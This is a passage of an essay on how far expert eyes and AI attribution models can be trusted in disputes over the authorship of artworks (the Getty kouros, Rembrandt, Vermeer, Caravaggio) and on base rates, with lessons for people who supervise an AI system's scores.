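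Evelyn Harrison, whose job was to identify sculpture fragments from the Athenian Agora, first saw the Getty kouros in January 1985, lying on its back in a basement. Nobody had shown her photographs beforehand. In the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), the record of a 1992 meeting in Athens, she recalls that "somehow it looked new". She then looked for reasons. The breaks in the right arm were supposedly recent and those in the left ancient, but they didn't look 2,500 years apart. The curls over the forehead seemed doughy, and the flat chest didn't match the strongly modelled stomach.

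The museum had seemingly strong evidence that the statue was ancient, even though it looked new. The marble came from the island of Thasos and is dolomite, which contains both calcium and magnesium. The geologist Stanley Margolis examined the surface and reported a crust of calcite, 10 to 50 microns thick, where the stone had lost its magnesium. Scientists advising the museum believed that nobody could produce this change artificially.

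The statue also came with letters that placed it in a Geneva collection since the 1930s. One, dated 1952, was supposedly from Ernst Langlotz, a great scholar of Greek sculpture, but its letterhead carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The postcode proves that someone lied about the statue's past, but not that the statue is modern, because a dealer selling a genuine but looted statue would need false papers too. Without the letters, there was no record of the statue before 1983.

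The geological argument weakened too. Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* reports that, by about 1990, it was known that magnesium could be removed artificially from such marble. The museum's scientists also found that most of the crust was calcium oxalate, not calcite. Calcium oxalate can come from lichens growing on the stone or from a forger's bath of oxalic acid. Norbert Baer, a professor of conservation, found it hard to understand how anyone could have confused the two using X-ray diffraction.

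Radiocarbon dating gave the crust an age of several thousand years, but it gave similar ages for crusts the scientists had made themselves with acid. Since an ancient crust and a new one could give the same result, the two chances in the formula are about equal and the odds barely change. Jerry Podany, the museum's head of antiquities conservation, also describes more than 200 attempts to fake the surface, none of which matched its complexity under the microscope. This is some evidence against forgery, but his team gave up on recipes that were too exotic, expensive or slow, and a forger hoping to make nine million might have pursued them.

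In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found a small fake torso that resembled the Getty statue in its shoulders and hands and was also made of Thasian dolomite. Rumors in the art market attributed both works to the same forger. The Getty bought the torso and tried to prove that its own statue was also a fake, but could not. The two works were carved from different blocks of stone, and only the torso had power-tool marks.

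Even professional marble carvers read the statue's tool marks differently. Peter Rockwell, a sculptor in Rome, thought a modern carver would need radical retraining to leave such marks. Stelios Triantis, the sculptor at the National Museum in Athens, saw traces of a fine point and thought no carver of kouroi would have used one to hollow out the stone. Both men had used chisels for decades, but nobody alive can tell them whether they read ancient tool marks correctly.

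Experts sometimes distrust genuine statues, which makes their distrust of the Getty kouros weaker evidence that it is a fake. John Boardman, an Oxford archaeologist, looked through pictures of authentic kouroi, asked himself how he would react if each one appeared on the market without documents, and found that he would have doubted several of them. Brunilde Ridgway, another archaeologist, noticed that critics had made the Getty statue impossible to defend, because they attributed any detail that matched a known kouros to copying and any detail that didn't to the forger's ignorance. She added that scholars had at first thought even the Kroisos, now one of the best-known kouroi, was a fake.

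Experts' impressions also depended on where they saw the statue. Marion True, the Getty's curator of antiquities, had found its mixture of styles troubling for years. When she saw it outdoors in full sunlight in April 1992, she found it convincing as a whole.

The Art Newspaper (1992) reported that at the Athens meeting a month later, none of the Greek scholars thought the statue was genuine and most of the others were uneasy. The Greek scholars had the best access to the originals, which may have given them a better eye. But they may also have learned from the same teachers, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

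For decades the museum labeled the statue "Greece (?) about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". When the Getty reinstalled its antiquities in 2018, it left the statue in storage (*The Getty kouros*, 2018). No laboratory test has shown it to be a fake. Harrison's first impression looks more credible than it did in 1985, mainly because the evidence against that impression no longer holds up.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

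In 1968 a group of Dutch art historians, the Rembrandt Research Project, set out to decide which of the paintings attributed to Rembrandt were his. A standard catalogue from the 1930s listed more than 600. Members travelled in pairs to examine the pictures, and the group then sorted them into three classes: A for Rembrandt, B for undecided and C for someone else. In the project's first three volumes, which cover 1625 to 1642, the group rejected more than a hundred paintings and put very few in class B.

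The group had expected laboratory tests to expose many later imitations. But most of the doubtful pictures dated from Rembrandt's own time, so the group usually had to decide between Rembrandt and a pupil, and had to do it by eye. Gordenker and Noble (2013) find the early optimism about such tests striking in retrospect. They write that scientific analysis has taught scholars a great deal about how Rembrandt worked but has rarely produced conclusive attributions.

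Schwartz (2024) criticises the project for treating authorship as a property of the painted object that only observation and comparison can establish. The project gave little weight to seventeenth-century prints after Rembrandt's paintings. That seems a real loss, because a printmaker of the time could be wrong about who had painted a picture, but for different reasons than a modern connoisseur.

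Judging pictures only by comparison also tends to compound errors. If a committee rejects the most unusual picture in a group of twenty, the other nineteen look more alike, and the next most unusual one stands out more. A painter who experimented as much as Rembrandt could lose many genuine works this way. Conversely, each pupil's picture that a committee wrongly accepts makes the next one easier to accept.

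The members didn't always agree, and some entries print a minority opinion beside the verdict. In 1993 the four senior members withdrew and left the project to their younger colleague Ernst van de Wetering. He dropped the three classes, brought in more specialists, and looked for different kinds of evidence that pointed to the same answer. He also allowed for more variety in Rembrandt's style. The final volume, published in 2014, reattributed to Rembrandt about 70 paintings that other scholars had rejected. Josua Bruyn, one of the four who had left, had suggested that Rembrandt's pupil Willem Drost painted *The Polish Rider*, in the Frick Collection in New York. Van de Wetering defended the attribution to Rembrandt.

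Nobody can tell whether these reversals corrected mistakes, because there is no known answer to check the rejections or the restorations against. Much of the change came from a different assumption about how far one painter's work can vary. Giving one man the final decision also removed the dissenting opinions, from which readers could at least see which verdicts were uncertain.

In 1969, the art historian Horst Gerson rejected the attribution to Rembrandt of *Saul and David*, a painting in the Mauritshuis in The Hague. The museum reattributed it to Rembrandt after a long restoration. According to the Mauritshuis' *Attribution Saul and David*, technical study of the ground layer and the build-up of the paint tied the picture to Rembrandt's workshop. But to attribute it to Rembrandt himself, the museum relied on the modelling of David's face, which it considered entirely characteristic of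 his work around 1650. It hesitated longer over the loose brushwork of a second phase of painting.

Art historians have recently tried to make this last step easier to inspect. *Rembrandt and Rubens revisited* (Rulkens, 2026) repeated a 1990s study of two very similar portraits of Rembrandt. The earlier study had attributed the Nuremberg version to Rembrandt and called the Mauritshuis version a copy. As part of the same project, *A replication study in dendrochronology* (Domínguez-Delmás, 2025) re-examined the tree rings in both panels. Tree rings can show the earliest year a painter could have used a board, but a pupil who copied the picture a few months later could have used wood of the same age. Experts therefore still had to judge the paintings by eye, and Rulkens had them follow a fixed procedure that limits their influence on one another.

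She also applied the procedure to an altarpiece in Antwerp. VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026) reports that the experts agreed Rubens had painted part of it and were on average 93.8 per cent certain, though they didn't fully agree about particular passages. Later scholars can see exactly where they differed. The 93.8 per cent only measures how sure the experts felt. To judge their accuracy, we would need to know how often experts who feel that sure are right.

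### A connoisseur in court

In 1920, a reporter asked the art dealer Joseph Duveen about a painting that Andrée Hahn and her husband hoped to sell to a Kansas City museum as a Leonardo da Vinci. Duveen, who hadn't seen it, called it a copy and said that the original, *La Belle Ferronnière*, was in the Louvre. The sale fell through, and Hahn sued him for $500,000 (*Hahn v. Duveen*).

Duveen assembled leading connoisseurs in Paris in 1923 to compare the two pictures side by side, and they testified that Leonardo had not painted Hahn's. When her lawyer asked how they could tell, Bernard Berenson, the most famous of them, spoke of a sixth sense that came from accumulated experience. He had studied the Louvre picture all his life but couldn't say whether it was on wood or canvas, and he compared the question to asking what paper Shakespeare used for his sonnets.

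Polanyi would probably have sympathised, since a person can recognise a face without knowing the colour of its eyes. But when the case went to trial in New York in 1929, nine of the twelve jurors sided with Hahn, and the jury failed to agree on a verdict. Judge William Harman Black refused to dismiss her claim. He complained in his opinion that some experts had taken the opposite view in their own books, and remarked that claiming to be an expert doesn't make a man one. Duveen paid Hahn $60,000 to avoid a second trial.

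Duveen's experts were probably right. In 2010 Sotheby's sold Hahn's painting for about $1.5 million as the work of a follower of Leonardo. Most of the jurors had therefore sided against a sound judgment, at least partly because the experts explained it badly.

The jurors still had good reason to be suspicious, because Duveen had chosen the witnesses and Berenson secretly shared in his profits. But cross-examination showed how well the witnesses could explain themselves, which is a different skill from telling a Leonardo from a copy. The court could have tested the second skill directly by showing them unfamiliar paintings and copies with well-documented histories, and counting their mistakes. A supervisor who presses an AI system for reasons risks the opposite of the jurors' error, trusting a poor judgment because it is explained well. This is a risk because a language model explains itself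 much more fluently than Berenson did.

### Two Vermeers in dispute

A current dispute over two paintings attributed to Vermeer also relies on an expert's eye, but this expert has written down what he sees. Adriaan Waiboer, a former head of collections at the National Gallery of Ireland, has studied Dutch painting of Vermeer's period for twenty-five years. In *Vermeer in Dispute* (2026), he argues that Vermeer painted neither *The Glass of Wine*, in Berlin's Gemäldegalerie, nor *The Love Letter*, in Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum. He prints more than a hundred images, many of them paired details that readers can compare for themselves. Bailey (2026), in *Vermeer expert casts doubt on authenticity of two paintings*, reports that Waiboer thinks "the human eye" may be more informative here than technical research.

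In *The Glass of Wine*, Waiboer finds muddy highlights on the woman's sleeve, a strangely empty glass with exaggerated reflections, and floor tiles under the table that are too bright for the little daylight reaching them. He suggests that copyists often make this last mistake because they give every passage equal attention and lose track of the light in the room. He describes *The Love Letter* as crowded, with short, untidy brushstrokes and a jerky signature that may have been copied from an example. He thinks *The Glass of Wine* probably came from Vermeer's own studio and *The Love Letter* may have too.

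One of his best pieces of evidence comes from Philip Steadman, who reconstructed the lighting in Vermeer's rooms for a book published in 2001. Steadman said he could not explain several shadows and bright patches in *The Glass of Wine*. He had no stake in the dispute over whether Vermeer painted the picture, so a wish to find fault can't have led him to them.

The ownership records are of limited help. *The Glass of Wine* was listed as a Vermeer in a Delft sale of 1736, and the earliest sale record for *The Love Letter* dates from 1892. A pupil's picture could easily have left the studio and been attributed to Vermeer by 1736.

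Waiboer's argument has weak points. One of his two main comparisons for *The Glass of Wine* is *A Woman Interrupted at Her Music*, which past restorers cleaned so harshly that he has to leave parts of it out of the comparison. The scholar Albert Blankert questioned in 1975 whether that picture was itself by Vermeer. Waiboer also concedes that a pupil this capable should have left more works in Vermeer's style, and that one of his own arguments about the date of a lost Vermeer is circular.

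According to *Did Vermeer Really Paint "The Love Letter"?* (Nayyar, 2026), both museums have replied that they take his assessment seriously but remain confident that their research supports the attribution to Vermeer. Stating the details hasn't produced agreement, but it has made the disagreement much easier to examine, because anyone can look at the floor tiles and a physicist who has never studied Vermeer can help with the shadows.

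A third painting suggests that more laboratory work may not settle the matter. In *Vermeer's Studio and the Girl with a Flute*, Wieseman, Libby and colleagues (2022) at the National Gallery of Art in Washington concluded from new findings that the gallery's *Girl with a Flute* was by an associate of Vermeer who understood his materials and process but couldn't completely master them, according to CODART's summary. Within weeks, the Rijksmuseum accepted the picture as fully authentic (The Art Newspaper, 2022).

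Researchers at the Rijksmuseum accepted Washington's observations but disagreed about how much one painter's technique can vary. They pointed out that the thick green paint in the shadows of the girl's face also occurs in *The Love Letter*. But that resemblance supports attributing *Girl with a Flute* to Vermeer only if he also painted *The Love Letter*. If Waiboer is right, the green paint is evidence against both attributions.

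### When a second kind of evidence helps

A second kind of evidence adds most when it tends to go wrong for different reasons from the first. Suppose a statue is equally likely to be ancient or fake. An archaeologist is four times as likely to approve a genuine statue as a fake, and so is a laboratory test. If their errors are independent and both approve, the odds that the statue is ancient are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If the archaeologist follows the laboratory, her approval adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A museum board that treated the two opinions as independent in that case would put the risk of a fake at about 6 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

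Something like this seems to have happened to Boardman. He first saw the Getty kouros in photographs, and when he visited the museum, its conservator convinced him that the scientific evidence showed the statue was ancient. He thought the figure awkward and its surface strange, but he could see how a genuine statue might have ended up that way. He later wrote that he had perhaps been "overpersuaded by scientific arguments that I could not adequately judge". When the scientists withdrew the calcite result, every favourable opinion from an expert who had heard about the test first also became weaker evidence.

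Harrison had also read a report by Margolis before she saw the statue, so she didn't judge it blind either. But her verdict went against the museum's evidence, so she can't have been deferring to it. A supervisor who can't keep an expert from seeing the other evidence can still give the expert's verdict more weight when it goes against that evidence than when it agrees.

Two checks can share an error even when the people who run them never speak. The Getty hadn't cleaned the kouros, but Podany thought someone probably had. A recent acid cleaning could make a genuine ancient statue look pale and new, and also leave oxalate on its surface. A critic might then count the odd look and the odd chemistry as two signs of forgery when the same cleaning caused both. Forgers produce shared errors on purpose, as Han van Meegeren did when he hardened the paint of his fake Vermeers to pass a standard test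 for age.

The officer can easily apply this to A and B by writing down which proposal she prefers, and why, before she opens the AI's recommendation. If the system flags B's preliminary data as suspect, she can ask a statistician to check the data from both proposals without mentioning the flag. If she reads the recommendation first, she can still consult the statistician, but she can no longer count her own opinion as separate evidence.

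## Disputes over AI attribution of paintings

An owner whose painting experts have rejected can now pay for an AI analysis. The Swiss company Art Recognition, launched about seven years ago, works from photographs and has built attribution models for more than 200 artists. Its results have contradicted the National Gallery in London and a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. How much such results add to the experts' opinions depends on what the models learned and from whom.

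### How an attribution model learns

In *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, Holland describes how the company trains a model. Its staff collect two sets of photographs. One contains paintings that scholars accept as the artist's own. The other contains similar pictures by other people, such as pupils' copies, followers' works and known forgeries, and sometimes AI-generated images in the artist's style. Both sets have about the same mix of portraits, landscapes and religious scenes, because otherwise the model could separate them by subject without learning how the artist painted. The staff also add versions of each photograph with different lighting or flipped left to right, and cut the images into small squares. A square of plain background may help the model learn fine brushstrokes, and a wider view can teach it about composition.

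The model is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable weights. During training it produces a score for each image, where 1 means "by the artist" and 0 means "by someone else". An automatic procedure compares the score with the image's label and adjusts the weights to bring the next score a little closer. After many rounds, the network can score paintings that weren't in its training data. Nobody specifies which features it should use, and Carina Popovici, Art Recognition's chief executive, admits that "we don't really, really know for sure" how the models reach their results, much as Berenson couldn't explain his sixth sense.

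The labels come from people. Popovici calls the company's datasets "the product of scholarly expertise", and *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a network trained on verified works and comparison pictures. "Verified" usually means that connoisseurs have agreed, with some help from archives and laboratories. An attribution model therefore learns to predict connoisseurs' verdicts, much as a reward model learns to predict raters' preferences. A network trained on the standard Rembrandt catalogue of the 1930s would have learned to attribute many pupils' pictures to Rembrandt, and it would still have scored well on a test drawn from the same catalogue.

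Like Goldberg's formulas, a network can sometimes correct errors in the judgments it was trained on. If scholars have mislabelled a few pictures for unrelated reasons, the network will mostly learn the pattern in the others and may give the mislabelled ones low scores. But if scholars have repeatedly mistaken one talented pupil's work for the master's, the network will learn the pupil's habits as part of the master's style.

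The company's work on a portrait attributed to Anthony van Dyck shows how easily people can overlook this. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* reports that Nils Büttner, the Rubens scholar, helped to validate the training images. He also examined the portrait himself and decided that van Dyck hadn't painted it. The model gave a 79 per cent probability that the work was not authentic, and the company describes this result as independent of Büttner's. It was only weakly independent, because if Büttner's idea of van Dyck is too narrow, the training set may be too narrow as well, and he and the model would both reject a genuine picture.

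Forgeries exposed by a criminal case make a better test, because their labels don't depend on anyone's visual judgment. Popovici ran her models on many pictures by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger who went to prison after fooling experts and auction houses, and reports that the models classified every one as fake. This is encouraging, but a model that called every painting fake would do equally well. We would need to know how the same models scored genuine works by the painters he imitated, and whether any of his forgeries were in the training sets.

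### The Lute Player

Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* exists in three closely related versions. Almost nobody disputes the attribution of the one in the Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg. The second belongs to the Wildenstein Collection and hung for years at the Metropolitan Museum, where the curator Keith Christiansen declared its authorship and provenance "beyond any doubt" in 1990. The third came from Badminton House, an English country house. According to Hyperallergic's *AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*, Sotheby's sold it as a copy in 2001 for £71,000 and suggested that a minor seventeenth-century painter, Carlo Magnone, had painted it. The British art historian Clovis Whitfield and the collector Alfred Bader bought it together.

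In September 2025 Art Recognition gave the Badminton picture an 85.7 per cent probability of being by Caravaggio. Its *Caravaggio's Lute Player* puts the Wildenstein version at 38 per cent and calls it a later copy. Whitfield still owned the Badminton picture and had an obvious interest in the result. *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment* (Busiakiewicz, 2025) quotes him as saying that the result "knocks Mr Christiansen off his perch". Christiansen had written to Bader in 2007 that no modern scholar would ever entertain the idea that Caravaggio painted their picture, and he disputed both AI results.

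Whitfield's best evidence is Giovanni Baglione's 1642 biography of Caravaggio. Baglione describes a youth playing a lute beside a carafe of flowers, with a window reflected in the water and dewdrops on the petals. Whitfield says this matches his picture exactly. The description counts against the Wildenstein version being the picture Baglione had in mind, since it shows musical instruments on the table where the other two versions show flowers. The description is much less useful for telling an original from a good copy, because a careful copyist would have reproduced the dewdrops too.

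The case for the Wildenstein picture rests on Christiansen's visual judgment and the painting's provenance. The Metropolitan Museum traced it to the collection of Cardinal del Monte, one of Caravaggio's most important patrons. Art Recognition calls its early provenance fragmentary, and David Van Edwards, a lute maker and president of the Lute Society, also doubts its authenticity. Like Steadman with Vermeer's shadows, he can check how the artist drew an instrument without having a view on Caravaggio's brushwork. Sotheby's has stood by its catalogue entry and also sees no reason to doubt the Wildenstein picture.

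Art Recognition presents its analysis as a tie breaker, and argues that the result is stronger because Whitfield's archival research supports the same conclusion. But the company trained its network on verified Caravaggios and doesn't say whether they included the Hermitage version. If they did, the network learned to classify a picture with this boy, lute and flowers as genuine. It could then give the Badminton picture a high score because it resembles the Hermitage one, which any faithful copy would. The Wildenstein version would benefit less because its still life is different.

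This would be fairly easy to test. Painters often copied the composition, so the company could train a network without any version of *The Lute Player*, then use it to score the three disputed pictures and several copies that nobody attributes to Caravaggio. If those copies also scored above 80 per cent, the 85.7 per cent score would be very weak evidence for the attribution, but if they all scored 20, Christiansen would need to respond to the result. Sharon Hecker, an art historian, told Holland that outsiders need the same dataset to replicate such a study, which seems a fair demand of a company that calls its result reproducible.

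### Two analyses of one Madonna

Art Recognition did publish a dataset after an earlier dispute over the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Virgin and Child whose owners hoped it was by Raphael. Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests* reports that Hassan Ugail, a professor of visual computing at the University of Bradford, developed a facial recognition system to analyse it. The Bradford researchers compared the painting with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* and concluded in 2023 that both were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Many art historians rejected the claim. Art Recognition's model then gave an 85 per cent chance that Raphael had not painted the tondo.

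The two systems in what newspapers called a battle of the AIs were measuring different things. Facial recognition has to match one person's face across photographs taken in different light and with different cameras, so it must ignore many differences in how an image was made. Art Recognition trained its model on the differences between Raphael's paintings and similar pictures by others, which may include the differences a face matcher ignores. A painting whose faces match very closely could still be a copy, so the two measurements don't contradict each other, although the conclusions about authorship do.

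A matching face does little to show that Raphael painted the tondo. Suppose that 95 per cent of Raphael's own versions of a Madonna would match the face in the *Sistine Madonna*, and that 90 per cent of careful copies would too. By the formula for updating odds, a match then multiplies the odds in favour of Raphael by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to 10.5 per cent. Even an almost perfect face matcher would not change this, because a copyist is trying to get the face right.

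Art Recognition made the same objection when it called the similarity between two Renaissance faces "hardly surprising". That is a good reason to discount Bradford's result, but it doesn't show that Art Recognition's own result is right. A model trained to reject Raphael's imitators can still reject a real Raphael that a restorer has repainted or a photographer has lit badly. The company at least allowed others to look for such mistakes by releasing its Raphael images.

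### Rembrandt's pupils again

*Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, October 2026) gives a supervisor much more to examine. The team built a system to help experts decide which paintings are by Rembrandt, a problem that occupied the Rembrandt Research Project for decades. Pace (2026), in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*, reports that the team used 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by other artists, drawn from public sources and the websites of 102 museums and collections. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor gives the most detailed account of the results in *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026).

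The team trained the network on most of the pictures and tested it on 200 that it hadn't seen. It classified 183 of them (91.5 per cent) correctly, meaning that it agreed with the accepted attribution. If museums had mislabelled 5 per cent of the test pictures, someone who knew exactly which pictures Rembrandt painted would have scored 95 per cent, while a network that reproduced every museum label would have scored 100 per cent.

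The 91.5 per cent accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In a test with the same mix as the whole collection, a program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would be right about 77 per cent of the time. Earlier computer studies reported accuracies between 78 and 91 per cent, but they are hard to compare with this one. In a test of 200 pictures, chance can also move the result by about four points either way.

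The kind of painting in the test matters even more. Only 158 of the 1,014 works not by Rembrandt were by his pupils, and another 223 were by his teachers and contemporaries. The network confidently rejected every work by Delacroix, Raphael and Jan van Eyck, but museums can already tell Rembrandt from Delacroix, who was born more than a century after Rembrandt died. It had the most trouble with the pupils and with works from the 1620s to 1650. Its accuracy at telling Rembrandt from his pupils, which is what connoisseurs dispute, must therefore be lower than its overall accuracy. Lorusso set a harder problem by using 1,578 images connected with 16 painters of Rembrandt's school, which leaves out most of the easy cases.

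More impressively, the network's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. When the team excluded the roughly one in six pictures on which its confidence was low, its accuracy on the rest rose to 95.8 per cent. This implies that it was right on only about 70 per cent of the excluded pictures. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. A museum could use the network's confidence to decide which pictures a specialist should examine.

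Arthur Wheelock, a co-author, was a curator at the National Gallery of Art in Washington for more than forty years. He judged 186 of the paintings, including every one the network had got wrong, without seeing its scores. His verdicts matched the museum catalogues 98.3 per cent of the time. They matched the network's verdicts 86.6 per cent of the time, or 92.7 per cent where the network was highly confident. He and the network also agreed on whether a picture was clear or debatable in 88.2 per cent of cases.

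Wheelock's 98.3 per cent may reflect his memory as well as his eye. He didn't know the scores, but he must have recognised many of the paintings and known what scholars think of them. The network had no such memory of the pictures in its test. The comparison would be fairer if he judged unfamiliar details cut from the same pictures. His agreement with the network also isn't wholly independent, because the system incorporates guidance from an expert curator, presumably Wheelock himself.

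### What the heat maps show

The Rembrandt system also produces heat maps that mark which areas of a painting pushed the score towards or away from Rembrandt. In a portrait of a man in a plumed hat, the face, the cloak, the lower part of the hat and details of a gold chain and medal counted most in Rembrandt's favour. Half of the most influential points were on the face and eyes. Art historians believe that Rembrandt usually painted the face himself even when assistants worked on the rest, so the map fits what they would expect.

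The team then covered parts of the picture one at a time and scored it again. No single detail was decisive, but covering the plume increased the score. According to Múlt-kor, this raises the question of whether a pupil painted the plume. Results from Art Recognition's model similarly suggested that someone else had painted part of *The Polish Rider*, the picture that van de Wetering defended.

A heat map shows which parts of a painting affected the network's score, but not why. The plume may have lowered the score because a pupil painted it, or because plumes were more common in the other artists' pictures in the training set. The team could distinguish these explanations by covering the plumes in portraits that everyone accepts as authentic. If the score rises there too, the network marks down plumes regardless of who painted them. The result for the face is also ambiguous, since a network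 trained mainly on portraits might focus on faces whoever the artist was.

Even so, these maps give a connoisseur something specific to check. She can compare the paint of the plume with the paint of the hat under a microscope, and that comparison won't depend on the network. Waiboer's paired details of Vermeer work in the same way. Philip LeDuc, one of the engineers, says the network's results are statistical observations to weigh alongside historical research and X-rays, and that human experts should still make the final decision.

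### How many submitted works are genuine

The team also scored a portrait of a girl that turned up in an attic in Maine in 2024 and sold for $1.41 million. The network gave it 84.7 per cent for Rembrandt, and the team concluded that considerable uncertainty remains. Yet Popovici had told the *Guardian*, about a nearly identical score for *The Lute Player*, that "everything over 80% is very high". To decide between these readings, we need to know how often a test makes each kind of mistake and what share of the submitted works are genuine.

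*Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations* uses two error rates from biometric checks such as fingerprint scanners. A false rejection occurs when a genuine work fails the test, and a false acceptance occurs when someone else's work passes. Suppose owners submit 2,000 pictures to a test that passes 90 per cent of genuine works and 5 per cent of copies.

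| Share of submissions that are genuine | Genuine works that pass | Copies that pass | Chance that a picture that passes is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| 1 in 20 | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 900 | 50 | 95% |

In the first row, 40 of the 2,000 pictures are genuine, and 36 of them pass. The other 1,960 are copies, and 5 per cent of them, or 98, also pass. So only 36 of the 134 pictures that pass are genuine, or 27 per cent. The test is the same in the last row, but there a picture that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. A pass always multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the chance after a pass depends on the odds before the test.

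The middle row is realistic for at least one artist, Egon Schiele. Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, writes that her institute receives more than 100 works a year attributed to him, and that about 95 per cent are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. If she ran this test on all of them, a work that passed would have about an even chance of being genuine. She doubts that AI alone will ever authenticate art reliably, partly because a photograph leaves out most of what an expert examines. She has a stake in the question because she authenticates art herself, but her figure for submissions is useful even if she is wrong about AI.

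The same arithmetic applies to the portrait from Maine. Rembrandts made up 23 per cent of the study's collection. If the score is well calibrated for that mix, about 85 per cent of pictures with such a score are genuine, and a score of 84.7 per cent also multiplies the odds by about 18. If one in 50 possible Rembrandts found in attics were real, this portrait would have a 27 per cent chance of being genuine. Auctioneers and bidders had already taken it seriously, so its starting odds were probably better than one in 50, but nobody knows by how much.

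The share of pictures that are genuine also affects how to interpret a negative result. Suppose that 95 per cent of the pictures a major museum attributes to a painter are genuine. Out of 2,000 such pictures, the test would wrongly reject 190 genuine works and rightly reject 95 others, so two-thirds of the rejected pictures would be genuine. Art Recognition gave London's *Samson and Delilah* a 91 per cent chance of not being by Rubens. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) describes similar results of 91 and 86 per cent against two compositions related to Jan van Eyck. If these percentages are based on the assumption that half of all pictures are genuine, they overstate the case against a picture that scholars already had good reason to accept, though they may still justify re-examining it.

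The 5 per cent pass rate for copies also depends on which copies are tested. If the serious alternative is a gifted pupil and the test passes 30 per cent of pupils' works, a pass in the last row means a 75 per cent chance that the work is authentic, instead of 95. *Verification of historical sketches* adds that it is usually impossible to list everyone else who might have made a work, so even a careful estimate of false acceptance covers only the painters someone thought to include.

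### What to ask about a score

Suppose the programme officer's system gives proposal A a score of 86 per cent for "promising". She should first find out what the training labels were. If past grant panels supplied them, she can't count a panel's later approval of A as separate confirmation. She should also ask whether a version of A was in the training data. A resubmission of a proposal that once won a grant could score well for the same reason that a copy of the Hermitage picture might.

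She then needs both error rates, measured on proposals like hers. A developer who tested the system on brilliant and hopeless proposals will report high accuracy, just as one could by testing whether a system can tell a Rembrandt from a Delacroix. If half of the proposals in training were worth funding but only one in 20 of hers is, the 86 per cent chance falls to roughly 24 per cent.

A system can also give something a high score because it is unlike anything in the system's training data. *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock* describes a classifier that was 98.9 per cent accurate on poured paintings but also gave high scores to computer-generated fractals. The paper calls a high score "necessary but not sufficient" and limits the classifier's use to poured paintings. A proposal in a field unfamiliar to an AI system could get a high score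 in the same way, and a supervisor couldn't tell from the score alone.

Whoever reports a score may have chosen which scores to report. If the owners of 20 copies each paid for the test in the table, on average one copy would pass, and its owner would have the most reason to publicize the result. The officer should ask to see every score the system has given, including those that applicants or sponsors didn't report. She can also have the system score a dozen old proposals that looked good but failed for reasons the foundation now understands, with identifying details removed, and count how many score above 86.

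## Turning taste into stated criteria and reasons

A score of 86 per cent gives the programme officer no reasons to examine. If someone could write down what makes a proposal promising, she could compare A and B on each criterion and see where her judgement differs from the system's. Polanyi thought such lists always leave something out, but how much they leave out varies a lot from skill to skill. In one famous case, it was less than almost everyone had assumed.

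### The chick sexers' cue

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, before they pay to feed birds that will never lay. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. They look for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump inside each chick's vent. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases sexers claim to have no idea how they decide. The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a published set of photographs of these bumps on and off for almost two decades without working out how males differed from females.

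In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. The bump is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

They put this on a single page that takes about a minute to read. It explains where to find the bump and compares the male's to a ball or watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree. Students and staff with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 photographs, read the page, and sorted them again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. A comparison group that sorted the photographs twice without the page fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience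 as sexers got 72 per cent.

The test itself helps explain why novices beat professionals. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals normally press on the bump to see how its shape changes, which they can't do with a photograph. Weighting each picture by how common its type is gives an accuracy of about 84 per cent for the professionals and 90 for the instructed novices. Even 90 per cent would be far too low for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with less than about 97 per cent accuracy would have owed it money. The professionals said they had needed two or three months to reach 95 per cent and several years to learn all the rare types.

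The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the page had captured part of the experts' skill. Before reading it, the novices tended to struggle with different pictures from the professionals (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, as we would expect if both groups were now using the same cue. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they tested it on, so it may fit those pictures better than it fits new birds. But some sexers had independently described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which makes a fluke unlikely.

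A skill can seem impossible to put into words even when much of it comes down to knowing where to look. That should encourage anyone who wants to write criteria for good research. But chick sexers settled arguments by cutting the bird open, so Biederman and Shiffrar could check whether their rule correctly identified a chick's sex. Someone who proposes a rule for recognising promising research may have to test it against the opinions it was meant to explain.

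### Ears, hands and forgers

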